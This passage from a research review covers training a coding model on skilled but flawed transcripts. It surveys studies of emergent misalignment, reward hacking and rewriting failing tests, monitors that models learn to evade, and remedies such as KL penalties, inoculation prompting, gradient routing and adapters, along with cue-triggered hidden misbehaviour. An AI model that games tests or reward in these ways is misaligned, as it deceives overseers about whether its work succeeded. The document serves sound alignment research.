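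Jagadeesh and colleagues' method teaches values throughout the skill training, with one conversation about conduct for every nineteen or so ordinary tasks, so the model never goes through a long stage in which only task success counts. This may be why conduct and skill improved together, but the comparison model had no such conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing them in works better than adding them before or after. When the resulting model was prompted to give bad medical advice, its average score on health tests fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. It also kept more of its good conduct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but in that test it was compared with a model that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, so the extra training alone might explain the difference.

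These experiments differ too much in their models, data and tests to settle which order is best. For the software firm, mixing seems safest, because it doesn't depend on values surviving a long stage of unrelated training or on a brief final stage undoing bad habits. Documents that explain the firm's values could come first, since they help most when later examples agree with them. The mixture would need to include hard problems where an honest attempt that fails earns more reward than a cheat that passes.

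## Fine-tuning on examples that are skilled but flawed

The software firm's best source of skill is its transcripts from the capable model, but most of those on hard problems are flawed. In a typical one, the model traces a bug through a dozen files, repairs most of it, and then rewrites the one test that still fails so that it passes. Suppose the firm has 5,000 transcripts on hard problems and only 250 are clean. Filtering out the flawed ones would discard 95% of the skilled work.

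Fine-tuning on all 5,000 examples would teach the model to repair hard bugs and also to rewrite tests. It might also make the model behave badly in conversations unrelated to software.

### How a narrow flaw spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 requests for help with Python. Each answer contained a security vulnerability that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight unrelated questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose those questions after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions chosen in advance,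 the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained one comparison model on secure code and another on the same vulnerable code, but with users who asked for vulnerabilities for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so vulnerable code alone didn't seem to be enough to cause the problem. One explanation is that code with hidden vulnerabilities suggests a malicious author, and the model learns to behave like that author in general.

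The effect varies a lot between models and datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had over 200 billion parameters each. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that conduct worsened in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Small models can show the effect too. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on vulnerable code, and it gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions. When they trained it on bad legal, medical or security advice instead, the rate was 20 to 26%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that incorrect advice did more damage than vulnerable code.

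These percentages are fairly rough. Most come from an AI judge scoring answers to a few dozen questions or fewer, and they depend on the judge and its thresholds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 that the problem can also arise in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. Their models learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score while defeating the purpose of the task, and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents.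 The software firm's model will work as an agent, so good behaviour in chat would be weak evidence of how it will behave at work.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no statistically significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 steps. But the task was to write vulnerable code, so the models still learned the flaw, and stopping early only limited its spread to other behavior. A firm that stopped early might have a model that behaves well in conversation but still rewrites tests. Hard debugging may also take longer to learn than writing vulnerable code.

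### Trusted examples and a penalty for drifting

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of using a small trusted set to stop a flaw from spreading. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions. The bad advice stood in for a specialised behaviour that a developer wants. The trusted set contained about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers.

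When the researchers mixed the trusted examples into the training data, the model fitted those examples closely but did not become well behaved elsewhere. When they gave the trusted examples enough extra weight to keep the bad behavior from spreading, the model became worse at the task.

A simple penalty worked better than the more sophisticated methods. It discourages the model from changing its behaviour on the trusted prompts:

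$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the flawed task data, $T$ is the trusted set, $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is ordinary behavioural cloning. The second compares the new model with the old one only on trusted prompts, so it doesn't directly stop the model from changing on the task.

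The penalty probably beats mixing because it uses more information from each trusted prompt. Suppose the original model answers a question about deceiving a friend with "no" 70% of the time, "probably not" 25% and "yes" 5%, and the recorded trusted answer is "no". If fine-tuning changes these figures to 70%, 0% and 30%, "no" is as likely as before, so the loss on the recorded answer stays the same. But the penalty rises from 0 to about 0.54, because "yes" is now six times as likely.

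The penalty takes its values from the original model, and the trusted set only determines where to apply them. If the firm's model already cheated on hard problems, the penalty would help preserve the cheating. The firm would first have to make the model honest and then use that version as $\pi_0$.

None of the seven methods avoided a trade-off between learning the task and behaving well elsewhere, although longer training with the penalty made it milder. The methods also gave less protection on topics further from those in the trusted examples. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, users proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics, including a related operation that the examples never mentioned, but it also began to confirm answers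 that it could otherwise tell were wrong. Trusted examples fixed this for greatest common divisors only when they showed the assistant correcting mistakes about greatest common divisors, not when they showed it correcting mistakes about capital cities. The firm should therefore expect little help from trusted chats about everyday ethics, and more from trusted examples of honest programming.

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on the same four datasets of vulnerable code and bad advice. Their version of the penalty applies to the task data itself.

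The table shows their average results for the 7-billion-parameter model. As in the medical experiment, bad answers within the training domain represent the behaviour the developer wants to teach. The last column shows how well the model learned arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings.

| Defence | Bad answers to general questions | Bad answers within the domain | Swapped arithmetic |
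|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34% |
| KL penalty on the task data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 36% |
| 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 34% |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36% |

This penalty almost completely stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, which requires behaviour very different from the original model's. It did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so the harm depends on how far the new skill is from the old behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues' version should interfere less, because it applies only to trusted prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) mainly studies replacing an inoculation prompt with removable weights, but it similarly applies the penalty to general instructions that show neither the skill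 nor the flaw.

The best results came from adding good examples that a misaligned model would find hard to predict. For each candidate, Kaczér and colleagues computed

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}},$$

where $L$ is a model's average loss on the answer, and chose the examples with the highest scores. An answer with a loss of 3 under the misaligned models and 2 under the aligned one scores 0.5. They left out refusals, which otherwise dominated the selection and made the trained model less coherent.

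These additions totaled only about 270 examples, roughly as many as Azarbal and colleagues used, but mixing worked much better here. The choice of examples may explain some of the difference, since Azarbal and colleagues also got better results with a more diverse trusted set. However, each of Kaczér and colleagues' scores comes from a single training run.

All these methods try to keep a flaw from spreading beyond its original domain. But the software firm needs to remove the flaw within that domain, because it wants a model that repairs programs without cheating.

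### Asking for the flaw during training

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the flawed response as it is and changes the request. The firm would add an instruction to each flawed transcript, such as "make the tests pass, even if you have to rewrite them", and omit the instruction when it deploys the model.

Two groups proposed this in 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, so every example had both traits. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

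The method should work because training changes a model less when the example is less surprising. If a model gives a response probability $p$, the push towards that response is proportional to $1-p$ (the size of the slope of $-\log p$ with respect to log-odds). Suppose the firm's model would rewrite a test 5% of the time without the instruction and 80% of the time with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards rewriting tests from 0.95 to 0.20. The debugging earlier in the transcript is about equally surprising with or without the instruction, so the model still learns it. The model can also associate whatever it does learn about rewriting tests with the instruction.

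Several results support this account. Tan and colleagues found that a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors gave no protection, which suggests that the prompt has to describe the flaw. After they trained a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters, the prompt "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation against capitals, which it hadn't done before. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts most likely to produce the flaw before training gave the best protection when used in training.

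The prompt also determines which unwanted behaviours the method reduces. Tan and colleagues used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on vulnerable code, reward hacking and even a dataset of strange artistic tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviours in the training data, including writing vulnerable code when nobody asked for it. This prompt might therefore keep the firm's model from becoming generally malicious but not from rewriting tests. To target cheating itself, Wichers and colleagues used prompts instructing the model to write code that passes the provided tests and fails on other inputs. Across four settings, their method reduced unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the intended skill.

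MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in their reinforcement learning experiments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Kaczér and colleagues had less success with the small model in the table, though a 32-billion-parameter version did much better.

Inoculation can also suppress the behaviour the training is meant to teach. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it write in capitals less often. If every example of skilled debugging comes with an instruction to cheat, the model may learn to debug well only when given that instruction.

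### Using the few clean examples for contrast

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) develops *stratified inoculation* for data much like the software firm's, in which 95% of examples contain both the skill and the flaw. The flawed examples keep the inoculation prompt, while the clean 5% get other prompts and are repeated until they make up 25% of the training data. The firm would show the model each of its 250 clean transcripts five times, alongside 3,750 flawed ones.

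The prompts for clean examples vary widely, so the model is trained to show the skill without the flaw in many contexts. Some prompts are neutral, and some are irrelevant statements, such as a remark about how long honey keeps. Others ask for the opposite of the flaw, or quote the inoculation prompt and tell the model not to follow it.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 under an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt. Both methods used the same clean examples, but ordinary inoculation added the inoculation prompt to these examples and didn't repeat them.

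| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted: ordinary | Wanted: stratified | Unwanted: ordinary | Unwanted: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / flattery | 94 | 95 | 47 | 23 |
| French / capital letters | 53 | 71 | 12 | 5 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 68 | 81 | 16 | 11 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 77 | 83 | 58 | 23 |
| Technical terms / reckless financial advice | 88 | 80 | 77 | 17 |
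| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 83 | 90 | 73 | 23 |

Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in every pair and lowered the wanted trait only in the financial pair. Across six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the flaw, the average unwanted score fell from 53 to 22, compared with 16 for models trained entirely on clean examples. Emergent misalignment also fell, for example from 29% to 11% after the medical training. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt gave part of the benefit, and changing the prompts on those examples gave more.

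The contribution of the flawed examples is less clear. In a further test, the researchers trained models only on the clean 5%, repeated until training was as long as in the other conditions. These models retained 91% of the wanted trait, relative to training on a full set of clean examples, while stratified inoculation retained 97%. The clean-only models also showed less of the unwanted trait under varied prompts. However, in the financial pair, 287 of their 600 responses failed a check for garbled text. The models could also already speak French, so 250 examples may be enough to bring it out. Repairing hard bugs is probably different, and the firm's flawed transcripts might add much more than six percentage points.

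The method depends on finding clean examples, and mistaking flawed responses for clean ones is much worse than the reverse. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 5% of the clean responses with flawed ones, the average unwanted score rose from 22 to 30. At 25% it was 44, and at 50% it was 59. Replacing half the flawed responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones lowered the score slightly, to 20.

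A flawed example mistaken for a clean one teaches the flaw under ordinary prompts, where the firm least wants it, and the repetition increases the damage. In this experiment, 5% of the clean set was only about a dozen examples. Mistaking a clean example for a flawed one does less harm, because the model still learns the skill, only under the wrong prompt. The firm should accept a transcript as clean only when it is very confident. Its real mistakes may be worse than the random ones in the experiment, because a reviewer who can't recognise one subtle kind of cheating will let all of it through.

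### Bad behaviour behind a cue

A remedy can seem to work because the tests don't resemble the flawed training data. Dubiński and colleagues use the term *conditional misalignment* for when a model behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that share some feature with the flawed data. They tested models after mixing in good data, after further training on good data, and after inoculation.

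In the mixing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of vulnerable code and helpful chat answers. On ordinary questions, the models gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was vulnerable code. When the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the model trained on 20% vulnerable code gave bad answers 22.3% of the time. The rate was 25.0% for the model trained on 90%, so the share of vulnerable code made little difference when the instruction was present.

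The cue can be a topic instead of formatting. In another dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were safe. The model trained on it gave no bad answers to ordinary questions. It gave bad answers 8.7% of the time when someone said they felt bored on a fishing trip, but never when they were on a road trip.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o only on vulnerable code, then on 10,000 trusted chat examples. Bad answers fell to about 0.1% on ordinary prompts and 0.41% with the coding cue. Even 0.41% is a large improvement, and the small difference between the two rates rests on a handful of answers. But after MacDiarmid and colleagues' safety training, the same pattern remained at a much larger scale when their models worked as agents.

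Everything the software firm's model does involves code, so a coding cue would not be a rare trigger. This makes the conditional rate more relevant to the firm than the ordinary rate.

Inoculated models could also misbehave under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on vulnerable code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Afterwards, harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced substantial misalignment, though they had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The version trained on vulnerable code for legitimate purposes also gave bad answers to 7.1% of questions when the prompt mentioned a class, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

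An experiment with a Hitler persona shows how hard it is to predict which prompts will bring back a trait that inoculation has suppressed. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 ordinary answers. When trained without inoculation and asked its name in that format, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of responses. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so unless a system prompt revived the persona. The researchers excluded one of ten runs, in which inoculation had failed. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%, and in some runs even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" revived the persona. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very similar to it revived the persona.

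*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5 models, a prompt was more likely to revive an inoculated behaviour if it produced internal activity similar to the activity during inoculated training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity of wording did, but the evidence is only correlational.

A developer can make the cue harder to reproduce by replacing the English prompt with an artificial token. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train such a token in advance and remove it when people use the model. The method worked for reward hacking but failed for flattery and harassment, and their analysis suggests that it hides the behaviour without deleting it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model that had learned a "quarantine" token also reacted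 to ordinary words. Its misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, and to 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine.

### Why some training leaves weaker cues

MacDiarmid and colleagues' good results with inoculation seem to conflict with these. One difference is that they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own responses (*on-policy* data). The firm's transcripts are *off-policy* because another model wrote them.

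Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, either its own (on-policy) or another model's (off-policy), with an inoculation prompt that asked for obviously incorrect answers. When they used the same prompt after training and asked unrelated questions, the on-policy model gave 11.6% bad answers and the off-policy model 21.6%. After on-policy training, prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt, or that asked for right answers, no longer caused misbehaviour. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

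Written reasoning also helped. After training on answers that another model gave without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 18.4% bad answers under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the other model reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning, and 6.3% when the data had the same answers with the reasoning removed. The reasoning may provide an innocent explanation for the false answer, such as that the user asked for one, but the 6.3% result suggests that its content explains only part of the improvement.

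Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than a Hitler persona, because it is less closely associated with evil. They didn't run reinforcement learning experiments to test this.

The firm can't easily use on-policy data, because if its own model attempted the repairs, the data would lack the more capable model's debugging. Keeping the reasoning in the capable model's transcripts is more practical, provided the reasoning describes rewriting the test as something the user requested. Including reasoning about how to hide the change from the user would presumably be worse than including none.

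### When clean data strengthens the flaw

The firm might check its flawed transcripts by fine-tuning a copy of the model on them alone, with the inoculation prompt, and looking for misbehaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can miss a problem that appears only when clean data is added.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of low-stakes reward hacking, such as gaming the stated criteria for a poem, with an inoculation prompt about passing a grading script. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. They then used a training set of the same size in which only 20% of the examples were reward hacks and the rest were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, taking each run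 at its worst point, and stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt.

The effect was much larger in other experiments. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 obsolete bird names, always in answer to a user called Michael. When Michael later asked about other things, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its answers. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for users with other names raised this to 71.9%. They also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, in which the flawed examples had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The classifier read 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

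Their explanation is that flawed data alone doesn't show which of its features goes with the flaw. Every flawed transcript in the firm's data contains both a repair task and an inoculation prompt. The model can associate cheating with either, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that it tends to choose the task, because the task is the larger feature. Clean transcripts contain the task without the cheating, so the model associates cheating with the prompt instead. A simple regression model gives the share of the flaw that appears when the prompt is present without the task:

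$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of flawed and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the flawed ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists associating the flaw with the task and with the prompt. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 flawed examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 0.76, whereas adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

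The experiments mostly fit this pattern. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 9.7% when Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching clean answers with general instructions, and 6.0% when they replaced them with school mathematics problems. But a large enough set of flawed examples sometimes taught the flaw without any clean data, which the formula doesn't explain.

Stratified inoculation also combines flawed examples under one prompt with clean examples under others, but it associates cheating with the inoculation prompt instead of with repair work. That is better for the firm because the prompt will be absent when the model does real repairs. A user, or an instruction that happens to resemble the prompt, could still bring the cheating back.

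The firm can reduce that danger by also putting clean transcripts under the inoculation prompt. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced half of the flawed responses under the prompt with clean ones, the prompt brought out the unwanted trait roughly half as strongly, and the wanted trait remained strong. Clarke and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, removing features that identify where each example came from, such as a template used only by one model. The firm would then need to test the model trained on the final mixture on real repair tasks as well as chat, and with instructions that resemble the inoculation prompt.

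## Confining unwanted behaviour to removable parts of a network

Inoculation prompting ties cheating to an instruction, so a user who later writes something similar can bring the cheating back. The software firm could instead tie cheating to a particular set of weights and delete those weights before anyone uses the model.

### Gradient routing

A neural network learns by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. For each training example, the training procedure computes a *gradient*, the change in each parameter that would make the example more probable. Ordinarily, every example can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of the same name, which lets the developer choose which parameters each example may change.

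The firm could apply it to its transcripts in five steps.

1. Add some new parameters to the model. These are the removable part, and the other parameters that training can change are the main part.
2. When a reviewer has flagged a transcript as cheating, run the whole network as usual but change only the removable part.
3. When a transcript has no flag, change both parts.
4. On a few examples, switch the removable part off and train only the main part, so that it learns to work alone.
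5. After training, delete the removable part.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the update

$$\theta_M\leftarrow\theta_M-\eta\,(1-m)\,\nabla_{\theta_M}L,\qquad \theta_F\leftarrow\theta_F-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}L,$$

where $\theta_M$ is the main part, $\theta_F$ the removable part, $L$ the loss on the transcript and $\eta$ the size of each step. The mask $m$ is 1 for a flagged transcript and 0 otherwise.

Routing has an advantage over filtering mainly when the reviewer misses some cheats. If the reviewer flagged every cheat, the main part would learn only from honest transcripts under either method. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the removable part learns features of cheating from the flagged transcripts, and that these features also help predict the unflagged cheats, which leaves less for the main part to learn. They call this *absorption*.

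They saw something like it in a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the model was trained to predict the word "California", they let that training change only the weights that feed a single number in the network's internal activity. Afterwards, that number was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas", which they had never routed. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, they tried to remove knowledge of stories about trees and forests. Routing removed more of it than filtering did whenever some of these stories were unlabelled. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more data.

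### Routing with wrong labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less damaging version for pretraining, *selective gradient masking*. The original method blocks gradients as they pass backwards through the network, which also disturbs updates to parameters it should leave alone. When a classifier confidently labels text as unwanted, selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally and then sets those for the main part to zero, so the text changes only the removable part. Text confidently labelled as wanted trains the main part with the removable part switched off, and all other text trains both parts.

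Shilov and colleagues first trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, they reserved about 3% of each layer for Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled (144 million tokens) and then deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A filter using the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens, though filtering preserved the model's English slightly better.

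In a test with real classification errors, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter that dropped only articles labelled as biology and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, masking left the model knowing less biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of further training after either masking or strict filtering, but only 13 million after a standard method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

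Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%. The filtered models ended up with better general knowledge than an unfiltered model, because the time saved went to other subjects. Filtering is therefore the better choice unless the labels are inaccurate, in which case masking is worth the slowdown.

The advantage also appeared in a larger model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 800 million parameters a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. When half the data had no labels, filtered models predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, while routed models predicted them only as well as an ordinary model does after 60%. With full labels, routing did about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion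 parameters. Anthropic has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models or used it in any version of Claude.

A firm that starts from someone else's pretrained model can't route the pretraining data, but it may still be able to move knowledge into removable parts afterwards. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with models made of many small networks, or experts, of which only a few process each token. They added new experts and trained them on hazardous text while training the old ones on general text. They then deleted the new experts and used a conventional method to clean up what remained. One model's score on a test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and rose only to 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the best conventional method, fine-tuning raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%.

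All of these pretraining studies removed knowledge of a subject, whereas the software firm wants to remove a habit that appears in the middle of skilled work.

### Learning from coding transcripts that contain cheating

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested routing on data very similar to the firm's. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained model and adds two equal sets of new weights, or *adapters*, to every layer. One set is the main part and the other is removable. In Qwen3-32B, the adapters together made up about 0.4% of the model's size.

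The training data were transcripts of leading models working through multi-step coding tasks. Half of them contained reward hacking, according to an AI judge. The researchers flagged a random fifth of the hacks to simulate a careful but expensive review that had found only those. Flagged transcripts therefore made up 10% of the data, and about 44% of the unflagged ones were also hacks. The flagged transcripts changed only the removable adapter, with doubled updates to keep the overall pressure to learn the same. Most unflagged transcripts changed both adapters, but a random 1% changed only the main adapter, even though some of these contained hacks.

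After deleting the removable adapter, the researchers tested the model on 99 new tasks whose tests it could cheat. They ran each task with an ordinary prompt and with one that explicitly told the model to find a solution that subverted the task. The table gives the results for the second prompt.

| Model | Share of tasks hacked when told to hack |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before this training | About 30% |
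| Trained only on honest transcripts (perfect filtering) | About 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as perfect filtering did, despite having flags for only a fifth of the hacks. The comparison without routing shows that deleting half of the new weights doesn't by itself explain this result. More surprisingly, GRAFT made the model less willing to hack, while perfect filtering left it as willing as before. Perhaps the main adapter learned to counteract the removable one on honest transcripts, and this effect persisted after the deletion, but the experiment didn't test this.

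A model that refuses to hack when told to isn't always better, because a user may want it to look for weaknesses in a test. Ward and colleagues note that such a model is failing to follow instructions, and they treat the result as evidence that routing can weaken a tendency.

With ordinary prompts, no method was clearly best. Models hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks under every method except ordinary training and training that only dropped the flagged hacks. The version with two adapters and no routing also stayed below 5%, and it solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT. The researchers trained only one model per method, and a model that hacked on none of 99 tasks could still have a true hacking rate of about 3%.

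The firm's case is also harder than the experiment. Only 250 of its 5,000 transcripts on hard problems are clean, compared with half in the experiment. If a reviewer flagged a fifth of the 4,750 transcripts that contain cheating, 94% of the unflagged ones would still contain it. The reviewer's misses would also not be random.

Ward and colleagues ran reinforcement learning experiments with a monitor that systematically missed some forms of cheating. Penalising the cheating it recognised taught models to cheat in other ways. In GRAFT, the monitor's output only determines which weights change and doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. After the removable part was deleted, the models rarely cheated in any form. However, the researchers had designed these tasks so that penalties would fail, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. In a variant where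 only half the problems allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did about as well as GRAFT.

### Supplying the trait and taking it away

Several other methods supply the unwanted trait from an external source during fine-tuning, then remove that source before the model is deployed. Supplying the trait this way, as with inoculation prompting, reduces the training pressure to encode it in the weights.

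*Preventative steering* pushes the network's internal activity towards the trait, whereas the steering used against toxicity pushed it away. The direction for a trait such as flattery is called a *persona vector*. One way to find it is to average the activity over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that don't. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the activity $h$ at one layer with

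$$h'=h+c\,v,$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $c$ sets the strength. At use, $c$ is zero.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of flattery or invented facts. Without steering, the models scored between 89 and 100 out of 100 for the trait in their training data. With the strongest steering, scores for flattery fell to between 28 and 76, but scores for inventing facts stayed between 70 and 95. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

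The steering also affected behaviour it wasn't meant to change. On one test of harmful requests, steering against invention cut the attack success rate from 72.3% to 4.4% in a model with 7 billion parameters. Much of this drop may only have reversed the effect of the fine-tuning data, which had made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Steering against flattery had small and inconsistent effects, and on one model it made attacks succeed slightly more often. Each figure comes from a single run, but the firm should still test more than the trait it is trying to suppress.

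*Inoculation adapters* supply the trait through extra weights. The firm would first train a small adapter on examples that show only cheating, then freeze it and attach it to the model. It would next train a second adapter on the skilled but flawed transcripts, then discard the first adapter and keep the second. *Inoculation Adapters* found that the examples for the first adapter can come from quite different tasks, so the firm wouldn't need cheating-only versions of its own transcripts.

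Unlike an inoculation prompt, an adapter can supply a trait that the model can't or won't produce on request. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter. The goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. A prompt couldn't help, because the model didn't know the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning to encode its answers, even though all the French in this training was encoded. An adapter also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it when asked.

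In three experiments, the basic adapter left none of the hidden triggers that inoculation prompting left. An automated search for other triggers also found none. This makes sense because users can't reattach a deleted adapter with a prompt.

Across nine experiments, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants that learn when and how strongly to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less, and one of them brought back several hidden triggers. Results varied so much between experiments that the size of the average advantage over older methods is uncertain.

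*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, a method from 2025, does the opposite of steering. It finds directions in the activity that represent unwanted concepts and removes them during fine-tuning:

$$h'=h-\sum_k (h\cdot u_k)\,u_k,$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the activity is $(3,4)$ and cheating corresponds to the direction $(1,0)$. Preventative steering with a strength of 2 changes the activity to $(5,4)$, so the trait is already present. Concept ablation changes it to $(0,4)$, so training can't use the concept to fit the data.

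In its first tests, concept ablation greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on vulnerable code, while the models still learned to write the code. The developer doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour that might appear later, but someone has to work out which directions matter. The model may also find another way to represent the same concept. In the nine experiments with inoculation adapters, concept ablation gave a worse average trade-off than the adapters.

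| Method | During fine-tuning | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction asks for the trait | A prompt that already produces the trait |
| Preventative steering | A fixed vector pushes activity towards the trait | Responses with and without the trait |
| Inoculation adapter | Frozen extra weights produce the trait | Examples that show the trait alone |
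| GRAFT | Extra weights learn the trait alongside the main ones | Flags on some of the flawed examples |
| Concept ablation | Training removes the concept from the activity | Directions that represent the concept |

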